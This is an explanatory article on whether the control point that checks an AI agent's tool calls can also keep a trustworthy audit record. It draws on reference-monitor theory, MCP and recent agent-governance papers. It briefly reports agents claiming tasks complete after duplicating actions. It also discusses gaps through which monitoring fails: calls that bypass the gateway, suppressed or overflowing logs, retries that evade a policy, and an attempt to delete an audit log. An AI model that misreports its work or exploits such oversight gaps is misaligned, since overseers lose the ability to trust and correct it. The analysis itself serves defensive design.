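# Can the control point that checks an AI agent's actions also keep the record of them?

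## What is a control point, and how did enforcement and audit come to be joined?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act on files, networks and other software. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the program carries out the request. An operation is anything the agent does that reads or changes something outside the model, such as opening a file or sending an email.

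An organisation that runs an agent can limit which requests go through by putting a control point in their path. A control point is a component that allows an operation, refuses it, changes it, or holds it until a person has answered. It follows a policy, which is a set of rules such as "read anything in this folder, delete nothing". Mediation means that an operation passes through the control point before it takes effect, and enforcement means that the control point's decision is applied to the operation. Because the control point receives the request and applies the decision, it can also record both. Many designs use those records for their audit trail, the protected set of records from which a third party can later reconstruct and judge what the agent did. The US military wrote this arrangement into its standards for shared computers in the 1980s, long before language models.

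### One tool call, from output to effect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between agents and tools. A tool's owner runs an MCP server, and any agent program with an MCP client can call the tool. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the current version dates from 28 July 2026.

The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) includes an example call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The model writes the tool's name and the query. The agent's program passes them to its MCP client, which wraps them in a "tools/call" message, adds the protocol version and the client's name, and sends the message to the server over HTTP. The server runs the search and returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model to work out the next step. A control point anywhere before the server runs the search can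 still stop it.

A control point can sit in several places. The agent's own program can check a call before sending it. A gateway, which runs as a separate service between the agent and its tools, can check the call on the way. The server can check it on arrival. Below the server, the operating system can check each file or network connection that the server's code tries to open.

These places receive different information. MCP messages now carry their type and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can sort traffic without reading the body (servers reject a message whose headers and body don't match). A gateway that reads only the headers can tell that the agent called "search", but not what it searched for. The July 2026 version also dropped sessions. Under the previous version, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client then repeated on every later request. Without it,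 anyone who wants to group an agent's calls into one piece of work has to link them some other way.

MCP also has a format for pausing an operation until the user answers a question. A server that receives a call to delete files can return a question ("Delete 3 files?" in the announcement's example), and the client then sends the original call again with the user's answer attached. One deletion therefore takes two requests, so a log that only lists requests will contain two entries for it.

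### The reference monitor

The theory of control points comes from time-shared computers. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force took up the problem of a machine on which people with different security clearances would run their own programs side by side. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine. The panel's concern was the user who already had legitimate access and could write programs, which is a fair description of many AI agents too. The remedy in Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind the program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this checking:

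- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof because its checks are useless if an attacker can alter it. It must always be invoked because any programs exempt from its checks become part of the security mechanism, and they too must then be tamper-proof and small enough to examine. The mechanism itself must be small enough to examine because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases or that nothing bypasses it. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the idea and "reference validation mechanism" for its implementation, but "reference monitor" now commonly covers both.

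Anderson also showed how an ordinary system fails the test. Honeywell's HIS 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But a program that wanted to read or write a file had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the confinement switched off, even when it was working on a user's behalf. So the machine did not always invoke its own check. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. The same argument applies to any control point that hands work to a powerful helper without checking what the helper does.

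Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the second requirement into a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. Remembered results can also leave gaps in the record. If a control point checks the first read of a file and allows the next ten without checking, it has made only one decision, and it will have no record of the other ten reads unless its designer provides for them.

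Mediation is complete when no operation can bypass the control point. This is a property of the whole system, so inspecting the control point alone cannot establish it. For example, a gateway may correctly check every call it receives while the agent's program holds a password that opens the database directly.

A control point also does two jobs, deciding whether an action is allowed and enforcing that decision, and separate components can do them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, listed them separately among the requirements for a secure system. An authorization mechanism represents what each user may do, and controlled execution holds the running program to those permissions. In an agent system, a gateway might receive a call and send its details to a policy service, which applies the rules and returns "refuse". The gateway then blocks the call.

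A control point's decision can differ from what actually happens. Suppose the policy service is slow to answer and the gateway is set to let calls through after a timeout. The service's log then contains a refusal for an operation that went ahead. The opposite happens when the gateway forwards an allowed deletion, but the deletion fails because another program has locked the file. Two kinds of log entry are therefore worth distinguishing. A decision record contains the agent's request, the control point's decision and the rule it applied. An outcome record describes what happened after the control point allowed the operation. A component that only decides can write a decision record, but it must get the outcome from somewhere else.

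### Logging, audit and observability

These three words differ in what a reader may expect of the text they describe, though people often use them for the same files, and the same line can serve as all three.

Logging means writing entries about what a program does, for any purpose. A search server that writes "index loaded in four seconds" to its error stream is logging. MCP has its own logging feature, but the July 2026 version deprecates it in favor of the error stream or OpenTelemetry, a general-purpose standard for collecting such data. The feature will keep working for at least a year.

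Observability is how far someone can work out a system's behaviour from the data it emits. For example, the same MCP version supports traces, which are sets of linked timing records that share an identifier. It standardizes the names of the fields that carry this identifier, so a trace can follow a tool call from the agent's program through the client and the server to whatever the server calls in turn. An engineer can view the whole trace as one tree and, if a search takes nine seconds, see where the time went. For this purpose, the engineer can keep one trace in a hundred and lose very little.

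Audit is the examination of what a system did, often by someone who took no part in it and has no reason to take the operator's word. If a customer's file disappears, the auditor wants to know which agent deleted it, on whose behalf, when, and whether the policy in force at the time permitted the deletion. The auditor can't rely on a sample of the entries, because the sample may omit that deletion. The glossary of the American criteria of 1985 described an audit trail as documentary evidence that lets a reader trace forward from an original transaction to its results, or backward from the results to the transactions behind them. Such tracing requires a linked and protected set of records.

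### How the two came together

In 1972 enforcement and record-keeping were still separate projects. Anderson put recording under "security surveillance" in the exploratory research plan, apart from the secure system that the panel wanted the Air Force to build first. Surveillance would detect security-related events, record and analyse them, trigger a response and produce reports for security staff. The panel saw two difficulties that are still familiar. It is hard to decide what to record, because any kind of event may matter at some time but no one wants to look at all of them all the time. The surveillance mechanism also needs protection against anyone trying to bypass it.

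Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a record might replace enforcement. Under this idea, which they called compromise recording, a system could use a simple mechanism that reliably shows when a loss has occurred instead of an elaborate one that prevents every loss. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, which the owner will notice. The computer equivalent is the date of last use that many systems store with each file. They had little confidence in compromise recording and listed it among the principles that apply only imperfectly to computers. A break-in to a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase any record of tampering stored inside the computer. On this view, a record is only as reliable as the barrier that protects it, which is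 an argument for having the most strongly protected component keep the record.

The Department of Defense (1985) joined enforcement and audit in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which it used to grade computer systems for handling classified and other sensitive information. The grades run from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The central term is the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. The criteria use this term for Anderson's reference validation mechanism, whatever its size. From class C2 upward, the trusted computing base must also be able to create and maintain an audit trail of accesses to the objects it protects, and must guard the trail against modification, destruction and unauthorised reading.

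The criteria require the base to be able to record logins, file openings, program starts, deletions, and the actions of operators and administrators. Each entry gives the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded, plus the file's name if a file was opened or deleted. Class B1 adds the object's security level. At B3, the record begins to affect enforcement. The base must monitor for an accumulation of events that may signal an imminent violation, alert the security administrator when they pass a threshold, and, if they continue, end them by the least disruptive means.

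The reason for joining enforcement and audit appears under the heading of accountability. A system must assure individual accountability whenever it invokes its security policy, so it needs a way to trace every act of enforcement to a person. Enforcement already requires most of what tracing needs. The base must establish who is asking before it can apply a rule about who may open a file, and it then records the same identity in the audit entry. The two functions also share a boundary, because at C2 the base must isolate the resources it protects so that they are subject to both access control and auditing.

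The criteria joined enforcement and audit only loosely, though. The base had to be able to record these events, but each installation was expected to select which ones to keep, to limit the cost and make analysis practical. At C2 the base was allowed to control only a defined subset of the machine's users, programs and files, and it had to audit only the objects it protected. A system had to meet all three of Anderson's requirements only at B3 and above. A C2 system could therefore have a compliant audit trail written by a component that nobody had shown to be small enough to verify.

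Enforcement and audit can also be assigned to separate components. Under the November 2025 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025), servers *must* implement proper access controls, while clients, which belong to the agent's own program, *should* log tool usage for audit purposes. However, the protocol developers' announcement of the 2026 version describes a single path for "audit and consent", used both for direct tool calls and for actions that begin in a tool's own buttons and forms.

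A Class C1 system enforces access rules but has no duty to record anything, so a control point keeps a record only if someone builds it to do so. Whether that record is complete depends on Anderson's second requirement, since an operation that avoids the control point leaves no entry there. None of the three 1972 requirements affects whether the record is informative. A control point can correctly allow a program to write to a file without holding any information about the task the write served. Engineers call this gap between an operation and its purpose the semantic gap. Whether an auditor can trust the record depends on who could have altered the control point or its log, and on whether the log is tamper-evident, meaning it was built so that an auditor can detect later changes even if nothing prevented them.

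## How does a control point produce a log while it enforces?

A control point can write the decision record as soon as it has decided on a request. In many designs, the tool's response also passes back through the control point, which can then write the outcome record.

### From request to record

The work takes seven steps.

1. Intercept the call before it runs. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source firewall, Aegis, which patches the libraries through which an agent's program talks to the model. Any tool call in the model's reply goes to a gateway first, and the program waits. Interception can also happen at the far end. The MCP server in Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* wraps each tool in extra code as it registers the tool (Zscaler is a network security company).
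2. Parse the request to find out which operation it asks for and on what. Inputs can nest inside one another, so Aegis extracts text down to 32 levels and treats the call as suspicious if it has to stop early. The agent's description of a file may also differ from the file that the tool will open. The runtime in Liu (2026), *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, goes by the file that the tool's adapter resolves, whatever the caller claims.
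3. Identify the caller. An MCP request can carry the client's name, but as Liu points out, that field is an optional description and proves nothing. The control point needs a credential. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the company's platform for running agents takes the user's identifier from a verified login token.
4. Evaluate the policy. The result is to allow, refuse or hold the request. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its agent governance toolkit, adds "warn", which lets the request through and flags it for review.
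5. Write the decision record.
6. Release, refuse or hold the operation. While Aegis holds a call, the agent's program asks for the reviewer's answer every two seconds for up to five minutes and does nothing else.
7. Write the outcome record once the tool returns. Solace's platform writes one such entry per call, with the duration and any error.

A refused request stops at step 6, so it has a decision record but no outcome record. Some systems act before they write the record, so a crash between the two can leave an action unrecorded.

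### The fields of each record

| Field | Record | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and entry number | both | the order of events |
| Request identifier | both | which outcome belongs to which decision |
| Session or task identifier | both | which requests belong to one piece of work |
| Agent, and the person or account it acts for | decision | who asked |
| Operation, target and inputs | decision | what the agent asked for |
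| Decision and reason code | decision | whether the request could proceed, and why |
| Rule and policy version | decision | which rules applied at the time |
| Approver | decision | who released a held request |
| Result: succeeded, failed or unknown | outcome | whether the operation took effect |
| Duration, and any error or summary of the result | outcome | what came back |

Published designs differ in how many of these they require. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, has separate fields for the user whose identity an operation runs under and the person who approved it. It also gives each refusal a stable code, such as "agent.scope_denied", so readers can still search for that cause after someone rewords the explanation. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the policy version and a hash of the context, a short fingerprint that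 a reader can later use to check what the decision was based on.

Liu sets minimum requirements for logging a refusal. The log entry must belong to the current attempt and identify the caller, the operation, the target, the decision and the reason. If the control point has to reject a malformed message before it knows who sent it, the entry must state that the identity was unavailable instead of giving a placeholder name.

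Microsoft's draft is looser, requiring only the time, the type of event, the agent, the action and the decision in its basic entry. A longer version has optional fields for the rule, the policy version, the approver and the outcome, which defaults to "success". If the code that writes an entry before the tool runs doesn't set the outcome, the entry will record "success" before the result is known.

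### A refused email, a held email and a timeout

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. A policy check blocks its first attempt, the agent retries with changed content, and a person approves the second version. Suppose that the mail server then fails to answer. The log might contain these four entries:

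```
#1  10:14:02  DECISION   request r-81   session s-5
    agent support-7, for user m.ortiz
    send_email to pat@client.example, attachment customers.csv
    REFUSED   rule mail-4, policy v12
              (no customer records to outside addresses)

#2  10:14:20  DECISION   request r-82   session s-5
    agent support-7, for user m.ortiz
    send_email to pat@client.example, no attachment
    HELD      rule mail-2, policy v12
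              (outside email needs approval)

#3  10:17:47  DECISION   request r-82   session s-5
    RELEASED  approved by j.lind

#4  10:18:17  OUTCOME    request r-82   session s-5
    UNKNOWN   no reply from mail server after 30 seconds
```

Entries 2 and 3 are two decisions on one request. The log doesn't mark r-82 as a changed version of r-81, because the control point received it as a new request. A reader has to infer the connection from the shared session, the recipient and the eighteen seconds between them. The current version of MCP has no sessions of its own, so the agent's program would have to supply the session ID "s-5".

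The last entry reads "unknown" because a timeout doesn't show whether the service ran the request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran agents against six simulated services, including a mail service, and kept a separate ledger of what each service really did. Byte-identical timeouts could mean that the service never ran the request, that it ran the request but the reply got lost, or that it would run the request later. Recording "failed" would therefore be a guess. Zscaler's sample log does mark a timeout as an error, but the request in its example only lists resources, so repeating it is harmless. If someone resends an email because of such an entry, it may arrive twice.

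The control point can sometimes correct the entry by checking the Sent folder. In Li's simulation, a search of that folder lags by two minutes, and even a longer wait may not be enough to tell whether the email went out. Li proves that no strategy based only on looking can both finish the task and rule out duplicates, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. If the email is missing, an agent that must finish the task eventually has to send it again, and the original can still arrive after that.

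Some services avoid the problem with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. A control point could then resend r-82 with its old key and record the result. Li's mail service doesn't normally accept keys. When Li changed all the services to accept them, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

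The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the outcome record. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

If the log kept only successful calls, it would be empty, because no entry above records a success. If the logger counted the release as a success, it would keep one line: support-7 sent an email to pat@client.example. That line would omit the attempt to send customers.csv, j.lind's approval and the doubt about delivery. As Nian and colleagues point out, an auditor who lacks the earlier steps can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. The operator would also have no evidence that rule mail-4 had ever stopped anything.

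Logs can also record permitted actions in less detail than refusals. Solace's platform logs refusals as warnings but logs decisions to permit a call at the "debug" level, the most detailed one, which operators often suppress. Its audit entries share the ordinary log's threshold, so an operator who suppresses debug messages would keep the refusals and the entries for completed calls but lose the decisions that permitted those calls. Liu found a similar imbalance after running 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows through several control points and scoring their records separately from their blocking. Liu's own runtime, HCP, left a sufficient record of all 18 attacks but of only 21 legitimate workflows, because it did not write the detailed entry that it writes for refusals for some ordinary successful calls.

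### What a refused request leaves elsewhere

Most of what happens after a release can be reconstructed from other logs. The mail server lists the messages it received, and a database keeps a history of its changes. Neither has a record of r-81, because it never reached them. This is the best argument for making the log where enforcement happens.

Docker (2026), which sells such a control point, made the argument in absolute terms when it announced its audit logs on 3 August. An action can be allowed, refused or held. Docker says a log collector can reconstruct the allowed actions, but "nothing outside the enforcement point can see the other two".

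The agent's own transcript is a counterexample. The transcript is the running text of messages, tool calls and results that the agent's program feeds to the model. It contains r-81 in full, because the model wrote it, and usually the refusal as well. *Metis* (2026), which presents a control layer for software agents, notes that a model provider's protocol may require a result for every tool call, even one that was denied or cancelled. In Yuan and colleagues' demonstration, the agent receives a block instead of its query results and tells the user about the rejection. Anyone who collects transcripts can find that refusal without access to the control point.

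Docker's claim is stronger for events below the level of tool calls. Its examples include a domain the agent couldn't reach and a credential it requested but didn't get. Suppose an agent runs a script that tries to contact forty addresses, and the sandbox blocks three of them. The transcript contains the command and the script's output, which may not mention those three. Held requests are also hard to find in the transcript. For r-82, it would show a call and, almost four minutes later, a timeout, but not the name j.lind.

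Even a plain refusal may appear in the transcript only as "permission denied", without the rule or the policy version. And the program that keeps the transcript is the one the control point is meant to restrain. So Docker's claim is defensible only in a weaker form. Other places may contain a trace of a refused or held request, but seldom enough to judge the decision.

A control point doesn't always write a good record of its refusals either. One of Liu's weaker configurations stopped an attacker from reading protected content through a revoked reference by returning an empty response, but the log lacked the fields to explain why the attack failed. In August, Docker's records covered decisions in its sandboxes but not yet those of its MCP gateway, and they never include the values of a call's inputs. An entry for r-81 in Docker's format would therefore lack the recipient and the name of the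 attachment.

### Write first or act first

If the control point releases r-82 by sending the email first and writing the log entry afterwards, a crash in between leaves a sent email with no entry. If it writes the entry first, a crash in between leaves an entry for an email that may not have been sent. The second error is less serious, because an auditor can check a doubtful entry against the mail server but has no reason to look for an email that isn't in the log.

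*LogAct* (2026), a design for agents built around a shared log, describes a long-standing database practice called write-ahead logging. The database writes a description of each change to a log before it touches the stored data, so that after a crash it can finish or reverse a half-made change. The method carries over only partly to agents, because an agent's action can be arbitrary code, with no fixed format and no instructions for undoing it. For example, the log can show that an email may have been sent, but it can't be used to recall the email.

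Several agent runtimes nevertheless write the record first. *L3M* (2026) stores the record of a call before anything the record authorises leaves the process. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) applies the same rule to calls with side effects, and its test kills the program before, during and after a tool runs. The program hands each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the entry survives if the program dies but might not survive a power cut.

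After the restart, the same program gives each unfinished call a stand-in result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A call that the crash prevented from starting gets the same label, so a reader of the log can't tell whether an email with that label was sent. The work lists this as an open problem.

Even when the control point writes to the log before an action, a crash can still occur between the action's effect and the record of its outcome. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several machines, reports an experiment in which an external service carried out the third of six stages and the agent crashed before recording it. With no journal, the restarted agent repeated the earlier stages. With a journal that treats unrecorded results as uncertain, the agent stopped after three effects and waited for the caller to decide. The journal could not show whether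 the third stage had taken effect.

To settle whether an unfinished action took effect, somebody has to ask the service. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured how much asking helps. Xu's runtime reserves a ledger entry for each action, marks it as in flight, sends the action to its target and then marks the entry complete. A separate store at the target shows what really happened. Xu injected ten kinds of fault and recorded 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. A version that kept the ledger but never asked the target about unfinished actions left the outcome ambiguous in all 100 trials where a crash was known to have struck after the action took effect but before its entry was marked complete. In the 300 trials that compared the full version, which did ask, with a version that had no ledger, the full version recovered every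 time and the version without the ledger recovered in 200.

Xu also found that without the ledger, all 170 effects were "orphaned", meaning that the target had changed but the runtime had no closing entry. This is almost true by definition, because Xu had removed the part that writes the closing entry. The target was also a small database built for the study, with evidence that the runtime could query. A real mail server may provide less evidence, in which case r-82 stays unknown.

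### When the log cannot be written

A control point sometimes can't write to its log because the disk is full or the log server is down. If it refuses operations until it can write again, the log stays complete, but the agent stops working, and anyone who can fill the disk can stop the agent on purpose. If it keeps allowing operations, anyone who can break the log can have the agent act without being recorded.

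Under Microsoft's draft specification, the control point keeps making decisions even when it can't record them. Recording must never delay a decision, and the code that stores an entry must not report a failure to the code that requested it. Events for export wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, each new event replaces the oldest, so a burst of harmless requests could displace the entry for an earlier harmful one. The system must count the events it drops, so an auditor can learn how many are missing but not which ones. The draft also requires the system to capture every governance-relevant event. When the queue overflows, the system can't meet both this requirement and the ban on delaying decisions.

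Xu's full runtime is stricter and marks no action complete without stored evidence. When Xu made writes to the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended unresolved. The full runtime's throughput was about one-seventh that of a version that let everything through and kept no durable ledger. Logging accounts for only part of this slowdown, because the full runtime also queries targets and seals its evidence. Two simpler versions that both refused invalid requests allow a closer comparison. The one that durably stored its authorisations and an ordinary log ran at roughly half the speed of the one that kept everything in memory.

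Refusing operations protects only the decision record, because the email has already been sent by the time the outcome record can fail to write. A sensible rule is to require a stored decision record before releasing an operation, and to leave the request visibly open if the outcome can't be written afterwards. A designer could limit the rule to operations that change something, much as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* uses write-ahead records only for calls with side effects. That saves some work, but an outage could then erase the evidence of a read, and in the email example the harm begins when the agent reads the customer records.

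### Aegis and its measurements

The measurements of Aegis are the main evidence that a control point can do all this at an acceptable speed. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Aegis paper, cite these measurements to show that auditable control points are practical.

The gateway extracts the text from a call's inputs and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as attempts to read password files. It then checks the call against the operator's policies. In the paper's simplified code, the gateway blocks calls that violate a policy, sends any remaining high-risk calls to a person, and allows the rest. Aegis signs each log entry and links it to the one before, so that later changes can be detected.

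In one sample exchange, an agent asks a database tool to list all users and then delete a table called "audit_log". The gateway returns a trace number, the decision "block", the risk level "CRITICAL" and the name of the pattern that matched. In another, an agent tries to email a customer's social security number and card number. The gateway returns "pending", although the caption describes the call as allowed.

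Yuan and colleagues ran three tests:

- They assembled 48 attacks from known techniques, and Aegis blocked all 48. The largest groups were eleven database injections and eleven prompt injections (text planted to redirect the model). Three attacks hid their content in deeply nested inputs. Aegis found it at levels 9 and 20, and at level 50 it gave up reading and treated the call as suspicious.
- They sent 500 harmless calls, and Aegis wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common injection.
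- They timed 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1. A model often needs between one and thirty seconds to reply, so a user would hardly notice.

The first result shows that the patterns catch attacks of the kinds they describe. The authors chose the attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that fixed rules may miss new variants. The timing covers extraction, the round trip to the gateway, classification and policy evaluation. The paper doesn't list writing to the audit trail, so the figure may omit that step, which was slow in Xu's runtime.

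None of the three tests measures whether the log is complete, because every call in them went to the gateway. The paper's threat model excludes calls that bypass the patched library, such as a direct request to an outside service, although its subtitle begins "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". To measure completeness, someone would have to let an agent work freely, record its effects independently, and compare that record with the gateway's log. Li and Xu each kept an independent record like this for their simulated services, but used it to study duplicates and recovery.

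The published tests also don't check the records of outcomes. The sample exchanges end with the gateway's decision. Nian and colleagues list the tool's output among the fields that Aegis records, but the tests don't compare any recorded output with what the tool did.

### Recording as a separate choice

Nian and colleagues describe structured evidence as a by-product of enforcement. Liu's experiments show that enforcement depends little on this evidence. When Liu removed only the audit code from HCP, all 18 attacks still failed and all 25 legitimate workflows still finished.

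Some designs separate logging from enforcement. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes writing the audit trail as a separate module, which a programmer stacks on a function alongside modules for authorisation and rate limiting. The sample module writes one entry before the function runs and another if it fails. The order of the stack affects what the log contains. Yu's example lists authorisation first and the audit trail last. If the modules run in that order, a request that fails authorisation never reaches the audit module, so the refusal goes unrecorded unless the authorisation module logs it.

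In Zscaler's MCP server, call logging is off until the operator turns it on. The code around each tool runs whether or not logging is on, because it also cleans the tool's output before the agent receives it. With logging on, each call produces one line with the tool's name and inputs and a second with the duration and either a short summary or the error. An operator can turn logging on without a restart, for instance after something suspicious happens, but the log then starts with the next call.

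Solace's platform, by contrast, has logging on by default, and an operator can turn it off for any component with one setting. Access control then continues as before, but a dummy logger discards every audit entry, and a line in the ordinary log notes that auditing is disabled.

Control points also differ in whether they store the log themselves. Solace's platform writes audit entries to the same output stream as its operational messages and keeps no audit database, so the operator has to collect the entries, protect them from changes, and decide who may read them and for how long. Docker stores its entries for 90 days in its own cloud service and can also forward them to the customer's security system, but only for customers who have a licence and an enforced organisation-wide policy.

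## Does deciding on an operation require the same information as auditing it?

A control point decides on one request at a time, before the operation happens, under rules it already has. An auditor works afterwards, looks at the whole run, and may apply a rule that nobody had written when the agent acted. For many rules, a control point can decide correctly while storing almost nothing about the agent's earlier actions. If it records only what its decisions depend on, the auditor will have very little evidence. An auditor can also check some rules that no control point can enforce.

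### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. A control point that refuses a tool call but lets the agent try something else is slightly less strict, and Schneider argues that allowing another attempt doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

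He derived three conditions from what such a monitor can know:

- The rule must judge each run on its own. The monitor sees only the current run, so the rule can't depend on what the program would have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad step through in the hope that a later one will put it right.
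- A run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property. It forbids some bad event, and every violation has a definite step by which that event has happened. "Only administrators may delete files" is a safety property, because the violation is the attempted deletion. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" doesn't qualify, because the reply may still come however long a customer has waited. A ban on secret data influencing an agent's output fails the first condition, because checking it requires comparing this run with others in which the secret was different.

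A fuller log wouldn't let an auditor tell whether either of the last two rules was broken. The log has an end, so it can't prove that a reply will never come, and it covers only one run, so it can't show what would have happened with a different secret.

Designers often replace a rule they can't enforce with a stricter one they can. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent leaks do this. For example, a control point that can't determine whether an email draws on a secret file may refuse all external email once the agent has opened that file. It will refuse some harmless emails, so an auditor who wants to know whether the agent tried to leak anything needs the text of each refused email as well as the record of the refusal.

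### Events that a monitor can only observe

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor would have to stop time to prevent it.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe clock ticks, for example, and most control points can only observe an administrator changing someone's permissions in another system.

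Two of their rules look alike, but a monitor can enforce only the first. That rule forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can detect it, count the clock ticks that follow and block logins until enough time has passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After three ticks without a delivery, the system still hasn't broken the rule, so the monitor has no grounds to stop it. The fourth tick, which the monitor can't prevent, breaks the rule.

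Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three things hold:

1. Every run that breaks the rule must become irreparable at a step the monitor can prevent.
2. A computer must be able to work out, for any run so far, whether it could still continue in a way that obeys the rule.
3. A system that has done nothing yet must count as obeying it.

The delivery rule fails the first test, because the irreparable step is a clock tick.

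An auditor can easily check the delivery rule from a timestamped log of requests and deliveries. Basin and colleagues describe checking compliance as simpler than enforcing it, since the checker only has to detect and report violations. Many rules for office agents, such as "answer every complaint within an hour", have this form. A control point can't make an agent write an answer, but an auditor can see from its log that the answer came late.

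An auditor can use the lack of an answer in a log to prove a violation only if the log was running until the deadline and would have included the answer. A control point can refuse a forbidden email without keeping this kind of evidence.

Some later models also let the monitor insert or suppress steps, which resembles a control point that edits a request before passing it on. Basin and colleagues note that one such model covers some rules that aren't safety properties, but they find it unclear how a monitor built on that model would interact with a real system.

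### One bit of memory

Take the rule "no external email after reading a confidential file". Schneider uses a slightly simpler version, which forbids sending any message after reading any file, and enforces it with a single variable that has two values. Adapted to the office rule, the whole mechanism is:

```
has_read = 0

read a file:           if it is confidential, set has_read to 1
                       allow
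send external email:   if has_read is 0, allow
                       if has_read is 1, refuse
anything else:         allow
```

Suppose an agent makes four requests in one session:

| Time | Request | On behalf of | has_read afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | read price-list.pdf (public) | m.ortiz | 0 | allowed |
| 09:05 | read payroll.xlsx (confidential) | m.ortiz | 1 | allowed |
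| 09:11 | read merger-notes.docx (confidential) | k.adeyemi | 1 | allowed |
| 09:30 | email pat@client.example | k.adeyemi | 1 | refused |

At 09:30 the control point needs only the second-to-last column. The variable would also be 1 if the agent had read only the payroll, or had read the merger notes forty times. A monitor has to distinguish two histories only if they require different decisions later, and under this rule all histories with a confidential read require the same later decisions.

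An auditor has to tell these histories apart, which requires knowing which file the agent read, when, and for whom. One bit can't supply any of that. If m.ortiz runs the payroll and the email was about a lunch booking, the refusal was only a nuisance. If k.adeyemi had no role in the merger, the incident is the read at 09:11, which the control point allowed.

Some of this information did pass through the control point. At 09:05 it had to look up the label on payroll.xlsx, so it had the file's name and could have recorded it. It would have had to do so then, because the decision at 09:30 no longer depends on the name. Other facts, such as that the agent was working for k.adeyemi, are never needed for the decision, because the rule treats all users alike. A designer who wants the user's name in the record has to supply it to the control point solely for auditing.

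Schneider describes an optimisation based on the fact that a monitor doesn't need to receive events that leave its memory unchanged. Skipping those events would leave even less of a record. Computers already protect memory this way. The hardware lets ordinary memory references through and calls the operating system only when one needs attention. After 09:05, no file read can change has_read, so a simple filter could let the read at 09:11 through without involving the control point. Every later decision would still be correct, but the log would omit the most important read.

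Combining several rules creates another gap. Schneider shows that monitors can run side by side, with each step going ahead only if all of them permit it. One refusal is enough to block a step, so an efficient control point stops checking after the first. Suppose an agent without permission to use email tries to send payroll.xlsx to a competitor. If the control point checks email permission first, the log will give "no email permission" as the reason and omit the confidential file. A person counting attempted leaks would miss this one. The control point could evaluate the remaining rules to complete the record, but that takes time and doesn't change the decision. It would be quicker to list the rules it didn't evaluate, so that the auditor at least knows which other rules the agent might have broken.

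Some published systems discard the information they use to decide on an operation. Nian and colleagues examined AgentSpec, a language for writing runtime rules for agents, and AGrail, which uses language models to refine its safety checks. Both keep the agent's recent steps in memory while deciding what to allow, but neither writes a durable audit record.

### What an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues approach the problem from the auditor's side. They ask what a defensible verdict would have to contain, and work back to the evidence it needs. Their verdict has five parts, written as

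V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, and c is the context in which it occurred. The third part, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the finding that the action complied with a stated policy or violated it. The responsible component, or chain of components, is r, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on one condition:

| Part | Condition | The auditor's question | A failure in the email example |
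|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a file read but not which file |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier refused attempt |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log omits the file's label |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the user |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a trace |

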